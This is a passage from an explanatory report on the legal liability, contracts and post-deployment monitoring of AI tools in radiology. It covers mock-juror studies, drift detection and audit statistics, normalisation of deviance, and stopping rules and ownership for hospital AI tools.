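Under EU product liability law, a patient harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the vendor was careless. A new directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* identifies this difficulty as a major legal problem, since nobody may be able to show how an opaque model produced an error.

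The British law on defective products dates from 1987, and it is uncertain whether it covers software supplied without hardware. The Law Commission is reviewing this law. A national commission on healthcare AI has made recommendations for future regulation. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, has responded to them.

In the US, product liability is mostly state law. The Supreme Court ruled in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that federal law blocks many state claims over devices with full premarket approval. Most AI imaging tools have instead gone through a lighter process called 510(k) clearance, which generally gives the manufacturer no such protection.

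Even so, a missed clot doesn't prove the tool was defective, because even a tool that works as described will miss some clots. The family would have a better case if the vendor had overstated the sensitivity, failed to warn of a known weakness on certain scanners, or released an update that made the tool worse.

### How contracts move the risk

The patient never sees the contract between the vendor and the hospital, and often the radiologist doesn't either. Four kinds of term matter most:

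- An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another party's losses.
- A **liability cap** limits how much one party can recover from the other.
- A **disclaimer** denies responsibility for certain outcomes, such as clinical decisions.
- A **"for decision support only" label** describes the tool as advice to a clinician who remains in charge.

Suppose a court awards a family $3 million and finds the vendor 40% at fault, so the vendor's share is $1.2 million. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor for claims arising from clinical use, it may have to reimburse the whole $1.2 million. If there is no indemnity and the hospital pays the family in full, it can try to recover the vendor's share. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, here $100,000, the hospital would be left $1.1 million short.

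In both cases the hospital bears the loss first. The disclaimer and the label can pass it on to the clinician, because they help the vendor argue that its tool only offered advice and that the doctor caused the harm by deciding wrongly. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. An American doctor who isn't the hospital's employee may then have to rely on personal insurance. In the NHS, the trust would normally pay, so the doctor risks blame more than financial loss.

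The label also has a regulatory use in the US. Since 2016, the law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so a clot detector needs FDA clearance regardless of its label.

A "decision support only" label is more defensible when clinicians check the tool's output carefully. If a vendor sells a tool on the time it saves, and the hospital then gives radiologists more scans to read per shift, nobody has time for that check. Contracts are usually confidential, so it's hard to know how often their wording conflicts with working conditions in this way.

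The new EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, and in the UK a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But two businesses can still largely agree between themselves who bears the final cost. A hospital can't hand over its own duties by contract, as a health lawyer points out in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026).

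### The American Medical Association's proposal

The AMA's issue brief on liability for clinical AI, published on 29 October 2026, gives separate responsibilities to doctors, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that doctors can't be the last barrier against harm when they control so little of how a tool is built and introduced. Tanner describes the AMA's principle as holding accountable whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

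Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA says the organisation should be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

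The other parties disagree mostly about their own share of the responsibility. Hospitals can't easily find the flaws in an opaque system, so they generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is asking the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

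The best-placed principle is sensible, and it would make the hospital responsible for the routing rule and the vendor responsible for the model's weaknesses. The proposed legal shield is harder to defend. The AMA represents the doctors the shield would protect, and "used as intended" could cover a radiologist who never looked at the scan properly. If the law protects the doctor and the licence protects the developer, as it did in Alabama, a family may also have nobody to claim from unless the hospital is at fault.

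Radiologists' views have been less one-sided than the AMA's position. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's adverse outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

Some companies are accepting part of the risk. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson said the state was considering shared liability. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. That would be a change from 2020, when *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* found courts reluctant to hold developers liable.

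### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have tested how an AI result affects the way ordinary people judge a radiologist. In their first experiment, published in NEJM AI in May 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) give these results for the brain bleed:

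| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, and they learned that half its flags are wrong | 48.8% |

For the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it and 63.5% when it hadn't.

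Some of the difference is reasonable, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in every version. If the AI missed the bleed too, it may have been hard to see, whereas a correct flag gives the radiologist an extra reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how reliable the tool's flags are. Participants who learned that half the flags were wrong stopped treating the flag as strong evidence against the radiologist. The clot detector in the earlier example is about as unreliable, with 47% of its flags wrong.

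The second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's workflow also matters. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist reported none. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

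According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 22-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 points. Reading every scan twice takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice will have to weigh the time against the legal risk. A first reading made before the AI result appears would also help a hospital measure automation bias.

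Unlike people reading a summary, real jurors see the scans, hear experts from both sides and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often radiologists would lose real cases, but the direction of the effect fits other research. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed it faced less liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce liability.

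Countries without juries could be different. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same pattern holds where court-appointed experts decide who is at fault.

### Putting a disagreement on the record

A hospital that wants to learn from its AI tool needs radiologists to record when they disagree with it and why. In the illustrative example, the clot detector flags 251 of 1,000 scans. Suppose a good radiologist rejects all 119 false flags and mistakenly rejects 13 of the 132 correct ones. Together, the records of these disagreements could show the hospital which scanners or patients are linked to the tool's errors. But any of the 13 mistakes could lead to a lawsuit in which the patient's lawyer shows the jury a correct flag and the radiologist's written rejection of it.

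Agreeing with the AI's flag is safer for the radiologist, because if the flag is false, the AI made the same mistake. Bernstein worries that radiologists will practise defensive medicine, ordering more scans to protect themselves. They could also accept more flags, which would lower the disagreement rate and make the tool look better than it is.

Not recording a reason for rejecting an AI finding wouldn't protect a radiologist much. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the images in PACS, so the flag would still be there. A short note made at the time, such as "streak from contrast dye, vessel clear on the next slices", at least shows that the radiologist looked. The double-reading result suggests that jurors would give some credit for this, although neither of Bernstein's experiments tested written reasons.

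The records can also help the defence. A hospital that logs disagreements and follows them up can work out how often its tool's flags are wrong, and a figure of that kind cut the share of participants who blamed the radiologist from 73% to 49%. The radiologist who has to write the note therefore bears a risk in that case, while the log benefits all the radiologists in later cases.

Legal protection for safety records is incomplete. A 2005 US law keeps material that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations largely out of court, but it doesn't cover the patient's own medical record. In England, a national safety investigator can keep what staff tell it confidential, but this covers only its own investigations, not a hospital's log. American hospitals can therefore put the clinical reason in the medical record and send the analysis of patterns to a patient safety organisation,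 while English hospitals have to assume that a court may see both.

### Whether individual liability cures diffusion

One response to diffusion of responsibility is to make a single person clearly liable. In the volunteer's dilemma, a party always acts when nobody else can. A radiologist who knows they are legally responsible for every report has a strong reason to read each scan properly, and the patient doesn't have to work out which of five parties to sue.

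One objection is that this only concentrates blame. Johns Hopkins researchers wrote in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that people see the human operator as controlling the technology, so responsibility "unduly shifts" to that person. They noted that people consistently consider doctors more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" position in which doctors have to rely on opaque tools and still answer fully for the outcome. Courts that hold doctors liable in this position give legal force to what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

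The disagreement is about whether the liable person can prevent the harm. Individual liability makes sense for reading the scan, because the radiologist controls how it is read. For the routing rule, it would give a strong incentive to the radiologist, who cannot access the rule, and no incentive to the people who can. It might also make things worse, because a radiologist who expects to be blamed for a missing flag has less reason to record that flags have been missing.

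There is also too little evidence of deterrence to support the argument. In a 2020 JAMA review of 37 studies, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that greater malpractice liability risk generally wasn't associated with better care. The studies compared places and periods in which doctors in general faced more or less legal risk. They didn't test what happens when liability moves to a hospital or vendor that controls a specific hazard, so the AMA's principle could still be a better deterrent.

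Sharing liability won't necessarily bring back diffusion of responsibility. Under the joint liability rule some courts apply, a patient can recover the full amount from any party at fault, so no party can count on paying only a small share. But a court decides this years after the event, and someone has to check the scan counts long before then. Article 26 comes closest to requiring this, by making the hospital choose its overseers in advance and give them authority and support, but hospitals using a clot detector won't have that duty for more than a year and a half.

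## Monitoring that can detect drift and trigger action

British radiology departments have guidance on this kind of checking, although most of it isn't binding. In March 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists set out four steps for monitoring imaging AI after deployment: list the tools, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act when a problem appears.

### The four steps

The inventory records each tool's company, brand name and current software version, and the years when the department first installed the tool and began using the current version. UK radiation rules have required such a list since October 2024, but only for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The College suggests including other AI devices too. It would also be sensible to record exact dates, because if a tool's results change in May, knowing only that the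 vendor updated it that year doesn't help much.

Radiologists have disagreed about who should monitor these tools. The College wants each department to name one person, who reports regularly to the clinical director. A local protocol should also set out who does the checks, how they do them and who is told the results.

The College divides monitoring into "people", "process" and "product". The department checks whether everyone uses the tool as intended, whether the tool processes all the scans it should, and whether its answers are right. Cook and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic noticed one week that a tool for measuring body composition had received far more user responses than usual. A new user who wanted results from a kidney stone tool had been responding to the body composition results by mistake. These responses can put information into a patient's record, so the team improved its training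 material.

In the third step, the department compares the AI's results with the best available evidence of what was wrong with the patient. Ideally this is a pathology result or the patient's outcome, but it may have to be the radiologist's report or a later scan. The department also counts disagreements between radiologists and the tool, and reviews the results for each scanner separately.

It is hard to get busy people to record their disagreements with an AI. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI isn't really monitoring, because some people click it and others don't. Another said that colleagues stop giving feedback unless they regularly hear what came of it. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) recommends on behalf of the European Society of Radiology that institutions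 collect the data themselves, for example with a semi-automated system and dedicated staff, instead of relying on people to volunteer it.

Staff should report any incident that harmed or nearly harmed a patient to the hospital's own system and to the Yellow Card scheme, whatever the vendor does. They should also ask the vendor about any change in performance and discuss errors at learning meetings. A rise in disagreement or a fall in sensitivity might lead to closer monitoring, a larger sample or temporary suspension of the tool. The College leaves each department to set the exact limits for these actions, so how well the limits work depends largely on when the department sets them and whether it keeps to them.

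### An audit for collapsed lungs

The College provides a sample audit for a tool that looks for pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) on chest X-rays. The audit starts in shadow mode, in which the tool analyses real X-rays but doctors don't see its results. Reviewers compare the results with the radiologists' reports and examine the disagreements. They repeat the audit after doctors start using the tool.

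In shadow mode, the department can calculate an "enhanced detection rate", the share of confirmed cases that the original report missed but the tool found. Suppose 100 patients had a pneumothorax, the reports missed eight, and the tool flagged five of those eight. The rate is 5%. This rate is harder to measure once the tool is live, because the reports may already reflect the tool's advice.

In the simpler version of the audit, reviewers look only at X-rays the tool has flagged. They learn how many flags were right and whether emergency doctors had already spotted the problem, but nothing about the cases the tool missed. In the fuller version, software searches all the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, and reviewers examine every mismatch between the reports and the tool's results. An X-ray counts as a true negative if neither the tool nor the report identifies a pneumothorax, so this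 version can't find the cases that both missed.

The College also gives an example of a trigger. If disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department might review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. If each audit covers only 100 X-rays, however, the rise is from three disagreements to eight, which could plausibly be due to chance. If each covers 500, it is from 15 to 40, which is almost certainly not due to chance.

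### Two updates that changed the results

The College describes two cases in which a software update changed an AI tool's results. In the first, a breast screening site upgraded the software of its mammography system, and the AI tool's recall rate tripled to nearly 50% of studies. The upgrade had changed the images' contrast and processing, and the tool was very sensitive to such changes. After the site set a new threshold for the upgraded software, the recall rate returned to the expected level and the tool still detected cancers well.

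In the second case, a hospital updated the AI tool it used to measure lung nodules on CT scans, then audited scans that both versions had analysed. The two versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change decisions about follow-up.

A tool that recommends recalling half of all patients would be hard to overlook, but measuring the nodule problem took an audit. The audit doesn't show which software version was right. Even if the new one was more accurate, a doctor comparing this year's measurement with last year's could mistake the effect of a software change for nodule growth.

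Vendors may update their tools more often in future. In the US, the FDA can agree a plan for certain changes in advance, so the vendor doesn't need a new clearance for each one. *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* (Carey, 2025) reports on work in Cleveland that supported independent local evaluation after such updates.

### What each measure can detect

| Measure | Calculation | Fault it can detect | What it can miss |
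|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity against later truth | Confirmed cases the tool flagged, divided by all confirmed cases it processed | The tool is missing more disease | Cases nobody has diagnosed |
| Share of eligible scans processed | Scans processed, divided by scans the tool should have received | A broken routing rule | Wrong answers |
| Override rate | AI results that radiologists reject, divided by all the results they see | A change in the tool or its users | Errors that both make |
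| Divergence from baseline | Distance between current data and data from launch | New software, scanners or patients | Whether the tool has got better or worse |

A hospital needs to monitor more than one measure. If a renamed protocol stops half of the chest scans from reaching the clot detector, the share of scans processed falls to 50% on the first day, but the override rate and the tool's sensitivity on the scans it still receives don't change. After a bad software update, the share processed could stay at 100% while the tool misses twice as many clots.

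Some measures are also available sooner than others. A hospital can count scans on the same day, but it may wait weeks to learn which patients had the disease. The override rate is available quickly, but somebody has to find out why radiologists rejected the results. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026) raises the question of how much follow-up is reasonable after a radiologist clicks "reject AI".

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

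Divergence measures how different two distributions are, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is a common version. Divergence is useful because a hospital can calculate it before anyone knows the patients' true diagnoses.

Suppose a tool gives each scan a score, and the hospital sorts the scores into low, medium and high. At launch, the shares were 70%, 15% and 15%. After an update, they are 50%, 20% and 30%. Call the first set *P*, the second set *Q*, and the average of the two *M*, which is 60%, 17.5% and 22.5%. The distance from *P* to *M* is

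*D*(*P*, *M*) = Σ *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*),

where *p* and *m* are the shares in each band and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. The distance from *Q* to *M* works the same way. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two distances:

½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*).

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In this example, the two distances are about 0.035 and 0.032, so the divergence is about 0.033.

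A divergence of 0.033 looks small, even though the share of high scores has doubled. The hospital therefore has to set its limit based on how much the divergence normally varies from week to week. With 140 scans a week, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.003, so 0.033 would stand out. With 20 scans a week, the average would be about 0.018, and the same change would be much harder to distinguish from noise.

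*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a single scanner. After a software update in week 6, the weekly divergence passed its threshold in week 7, which led staff to look for the cause. In week 8 they did a "scoped" rollback, undoing only part of the system's changes. They paused the AI tool while they fixed errors in image preprocessing, then retested it and switched it back on. By week 10 the divergence was back to normal.

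The threshold breach didn't by itself show that the tool had got worse. If a hospital starts receiving sicker patients, the scores will shift even if the tool is working properly. The mix of scores might also barely change if the tool begins to miss clots while producing more false flags. Venugopal and colleagues recommend a root cause analysis after a breach to find out whether the problem is in the AI or in the data and systems around it.

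Other methods check each scan individually. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five separate models check a brain bleed detector. If few of them agree with it, the radiologist sees a warning to look more closely. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about positive results were useful. When the detector had found no bleed and bleeds were rare, false warnings often outweighed the benefit. A hospital would also need labelled scans to train the five models for each new use.

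### A trial run at two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform by running two commercial AI tools on 898 past chest X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

At the first trust, the platform flagged 78 images as unusual. About 90% had a genuine image problem, such as a badly positioned patient or a medical device in the picture.

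The platform also tracked how often the tools reported each finding, using CUSUM (cumulative sum) charts. A model estimates how likely a positive result is for a patient of that age and sex. Each result moves a running total up or down, depending on whether it fits better with stable performance or with a doubling of the odds of a positive result. A similar chart tests for a halving of the odds. Because the evidence accumulates, a CUSUM chart can detect a small, lasting change that would be hard to see in any single week. The researchers used 5,000 simulations per finding to set limits that a stable tool would cross only about 5% of the time.

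Four findings crossed a limit, although neither vendor had updated its software during the study. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these signals may have been due to chance, because so many charts were running at once.

They couldn't repeat this analysis at the second trust because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the relevant part was gone by the time they extracted the data. A hospital that noticed a fault after six weeks could lose the evidence in the same way.

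### How many scans an audit needs

Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 0.90 at launch and a hospital wants to know if it falls to 0.80. The hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed positive cases it needs is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.90 − 0.80)]² ≈ 69.

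The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The hospital would react if the tool missed 12 or more of the 69. By exact calculation, this would happen about 4% of the time if sensitivity were still 0.90, and about 75% of the time if it had fallen to 0.80. The chance of noticing the drop is slightly below 80% because misses come in whole numbers.

Finding 69 positive cases takes many more scans, depending on how common the disease is.

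| Share of patients with the disease | Scans needed | Time at 20 scans a day | Time at 4 scans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 460 | 23 days | 115 days |
| 5% | 1,380 | 69 days | 345 days |
| 1% | 6,900 | 345 days | 4.7 years |

Somebody also has to determine the correct reading of each scan. If an expert took ten minutes per scan, 460 scans would take about 77 hours and 6,900 would take 1,150 hours. Using the existing reports takes much less time, but the audit can't count the cases that the radiologist missed.

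Even these numbers are optimistic, because the calculation treats the launch sensitivity of 0.90 as exact. If it came from a test on 100 patients with the disease, the true sensitivity could plausibly have been between 0.83 and 0.94. Cuocolo and colleagues want vendors to publish this uncertainty alongside their accuracy figures.

A fault that affects only one scanner is harder to detect in combined data. If sensitivity drops to 0.80 on one of two equally busy scanners, combined sensitivity falls only to 0.85. Detecting this takes about 253 positive cases, or 84 days at 20 scans a day when 15% of patients have the disease. If the hospital analyses each scanner separately, detection takes only 46 days.

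A 2024 statement on AI by five radiology societies suggests re-evaluating a tool at least once a year, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2024). A small hospital can't do that for a rare disease with new patients alone. It would probably have updated the tool several times before it had enough cases to judge the first version.

But a daily scan count works even at a small hospital. The hospital can also keep a set of old scans with known diagnoses and run them through the tool after each update. If the set contains 69 confirmed cases, the rarity of the disease no longer matters and the test takes about a day. This would detect a bad update to the AI, but not a problem with images from a new scanner, because the old scans would be unchanged.

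### Local monitoring and shared registries

Small hospitals can also pool their data. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, studied 332,809 head CT scans done over six months at 37 American radiology practices. The average practice did about 9,000 scans in those six months, so it would need four to five months to reach 6,900 scans. Together, the practices reached that number about every four days.

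Pooling results across sites works best when a fault affects all of them, as a bad vendor update might, but it can hide a fault at one site. If one of 37 equal-sized practices has a new scanner on which sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the combined sensitivity falls by only 0.003. A registry therefore has to compare each site with the others as well as pool their results.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry for this purpose called Assess-AI. Hospitals send it details of each scan, the AI result, the patient's demographics and the radiologist's report with identifying information removed. The college's *Assess-AI FAQs* says that hospitals can compare their results with national benchmarks and with similar facilities. Participation costs from $1,500 for the smallest organisations to $12,500 for the largest, plus a one-time $500 registration fee. That is probably much less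 than building a monitoring system, but the hospital still has to install software, connect its data and find somebody to read the registry's reports.

Radiology Business's *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were joining. In 2026 the ACR also approved what it describes as the first practice parameter for imaging AI (ACR, 2026), which sets out steps for imaging facilities to follow.

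Assess-AI's main weakness is that it checks AI results against radiologists' reports. A language model extracts findings from each report, such as whether the patient had a brain bleed, and the registry counts how often the AI result agrees with them. ACR calls these findings "surrogate ground truth". If the AI and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the registry counts that as agreement. If radiologists across the country began to defer to the same tool, agreement would rise everywhere, and so would the national benchmark.

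The registry also cannot catch a routing fault quickly. Its agreement reports are updated monthly, according to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, so hospitals still need to count scans themselves.

In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists keeps a voluntary registry of which trusts use which tools, so a trust can find others with the same product and compare experiences. But Chow and colleagues reported in 2025 that it held no performance data. One British radiologist in their study suggested that regional imaging networks could build shared sets of scans with known diagnoses, which would particularly help small hospitals.

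Fang and colleagues argue that individual institutions can't do all this monitoring alone. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of deployment. This would help because a hospital can't calculate a divergence if the tool doesn't export its scores.

### How monitoring can be normalised

Normalisation of deviance can also affect the monitoring system itself. Suppose a hospital decides to investigate whenever disagreement between radiologists and the tool goes above 5%. In March it reaches 6%. The committee reviews the cases, finds no evidence of harm and raises the limit to 7%. In July disagreement reaches 8%, and the committee raises the limit to 9%. A year later, the committee treats 12% as normal, and the minutes record a careful review at every step. NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage in much the same way.

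The breast screening site adjusted the tool's own threshold until the recall rate was right again, without raising any alarm limit, whereas the hypothetical committee left the tool unchanged and made its alarm less sensitive.

Some monitoring software compares each month's results with the previous month's, which can loosen a limit without any committee deciding to. If a tool's sensitivity falls by one percentage point a month, it drops from 0.90 to 0.80 in ten months, but each comparison shows a fall of only one point. Venugopal and colleagues' method avoids this by comparing current results with a baseline from the start of deployment.

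Alerts can also become so frequent that nobody reads them. A hospital that checks four measures for each of ten tools every week does 40 checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about two false alarms a week, or roughly 100 a year. If there are also two real faults that year, only about one alert in 50 will reflect one. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would cut false alarms to about two a year, but only large changes would trigger an alert. A limit this strict can work for scan counts, because a broken routing rule usually changes them by a large amount.

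A fall in disagreement with the AI is harder to recognise as a possible problem because it looks like good news. In the study by Luis and colleagues, four readers at the second NHS trust reviewed AI results over ten sessions. The study's model implies that their agreement with the AI rose from about 70% to about 83%. Agreement did not change consistently at the first trust.

The researchers suggest that automation bias may have been developing at the second trust, but accept that the readers may just have learned when to trust the tools. They had no independent diagnoses to show which explanation was right. Tiredness and distraction are also possible explanations, because the readers at the second trust were trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work. Those at the first were mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated time. No individual reader's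 agreement changed enough to cross the study's control limits.

The large US clot study found a similar fall in the share of flags that radiologists rejected, and it couldn't separate learning from deference either. The College's illustrative trigger for pneumothorax is a rise in disagreement, so a department that copied it wouldn't investigate a fall. A limit on change in either direction would be better.

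### Stopping rules set before launch

The simplest protection against this drift in standards is to set limits before the tool goes live, when nobody depends on it yet. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, recommends specifying in advance which events require a formal reassessment and, if necessary, suspension. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer* calls such limits "exit criteria". *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* similarly argues that ethical guidance in clinical trials becomes enforceable only when the protocol defines both the threshold and the response in advance.

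For the clot detector, the rules might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and each hospital would have to adjust them.

| Measure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans processed | Below 80% on any scanner in one day | Tell every radiologist and check the routing rule |
| Sensitivity | 12 or more misses in 69 confirmed cases | Repeat the audit at once; suspend the tool if it fails again |
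| Divergence | Above the limit for two weeks on any scanner | Look for the cause and pause the tool on that scanner |
| Override rate | Less than half or more than double the launch rate over three months | Have radiologists read a sample without the AI |

Requiring a second failed audit before suspending the tool makes a suspension due to chance less likely. A hospital that ran 12 audits a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tool's sensitivity stayed at 0.90. If it suspended the tool only after two failures in a row, the risk of an unnecessary suspension would fall to about one in 600 for each pair of audits. However, if the tool's sensitivity had fallen to 0.80, a pair of audits would lead to suspension only about 56% of the time.

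Which risk matters more depends on how the hospital uses the tool. If radiologists read every scan carefully, a clot detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 may still find clots they would have missed, so switching it off could do harm. If the hospital uses the tool to decide which scans can wait, it may be safer to suspend the tool after the first failure and use the second audit to decide whether to switch it back on.

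Hospitals sometimes have good reasons to change a limit. The Mayo team updates its normal ranges for scanner settings and patient characteristics, but only after the tool has performed adequately under the new conditions. Other hospitals could require the same kind of evidence and keep the original limit visible on the chart, so that a committee that has raised the limit repeatedly can at least see the total change.

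### Regular readings without the AI

A hospital can check whether radiologists are deferring to the tool by regularly asking them for provisional readings before the AI result appears. Limits on agreement can't show this.

Suppose radiologists normally reject 12% of the tool's flags, but report no clot in 25% of flagged scans when they read a random sample of flagged and unflagged scans in this way. This suggests that the tool changes their minds on about 13 of every 100 flagged scans. Independent experts can then check how many of the flagged scans that the radiologists first reported as having no clot do contain one.

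Hospitals need to sample unflagged scans separately. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that if AI tools reported normal X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists could still read a random selection of them as a continuing audit. In the earlier clot example, about one in 42 unflagged scans contained a clot. At that rate, a hospital that had experts re-read ten random unflagged scans a week would find about 12 clots a year. It could then check how many of these the original radiologist had also missed, which ordinary monitoring can't measure.

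These readings take time, and radiologists who know they are being tested may search more carefully than usual. The hospital could keep the readings closer to ordinary work by choosing scans at random throughout the year and hiding the AI result for the first few minutes.

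## Giving people the authority and the means to object

A stopping rule protects patients only if somebody is willing and able to apply it. The hypothetical committee that kept raising its disagreement limit had a rule, met on schedule and wrote careful minutes. Barkett and colleagues argue that normalisation usually happens while people are following procedures, so new rules and compliance checks are unlikely to stop it on their own. They recommend changing who can halt a project and what happens when someone objects.

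Barkett and colleagues wrote about companies that develop advanced AI, not hospitals. Besides Challenger, they draw on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. The researchers accept that they can't prove the same thing is happening at AI companies, because the full evidence appears only after a disaster.

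### What carries over to hospitals

A radiologist who campaigned for an AI tool and then helps review it is in a similar position to those Boeing employees, though with much less money at stake. Hospitals also have production pressure and structural secrecy.

Other parts of the argument fit hospitals less well. Many hospitals aren't following the rules they already have. In England, 70% of deployments have neither safety document, so enforcing the existing rule would probably help. Hospitals also get far more feedback than NASA did. The shuttle flew 25 times in five years, while a clot detector may process 20 scans a day, so a hospital can measure the tool's errors without waiting for a disaster.

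Stopping is also easier for a hospital than for an AI company. A hospital that switches off a clot detector can read scans as it did before, whereas a company that delays a product may lose customers. The hospital loses this advantage if it has cut staff on the assumption that the tool will always be there.

The measures below address different causes, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside clinical AI.

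| Measure | Cause it addresses | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| One owner per tool, with a deputy | Diffusion of responsibility | Reasoning and laboratory games |
| Independent power to suspend | Production pressure, weak oversight | Hospital studies of other hazards; spaceflight |
| Written replies to objections | Structural secrecy | Analogy with spaceflight and aviation |
| Pre-mortem | False assurance from past success | Experiments outside hospitals |
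| Blame-free learning meetings | Silence about errors | Hospital studies of other errors; aviation |
| Reporting and fixing workarounds | Shortcuts that become routine | Hospital studies of barcode scanners |
| Protected time | Production pressure | Reasoning; an existing rule on radiation safety |
| Contract terms | Diffusion between hospital and vendor | Legal practice |

### An owner and a deputy for each tool

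A hospital can use one page to name an owner and a deputy for each tool and to assign one person to each job, from testing updates to checking that scans arrive. The page also lists what other staff have to tell the owner, such as a planned change to a protocol name.

The deputy can prevent most missed checks. If the owner misses one weekly check in ten and the deputy covers nine out of ten of those absences, missed checks fall from about five a year to one every two years, provided the two don't take the same week off.

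The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health organisations and companies. The guidance calls for one or more designated people with technical expertise to lead the use of AI across a healthcare organisation. That is a sensible post, but someone who leads on 40 tools can't watch each of them closely, so each tool still needs its own owner.

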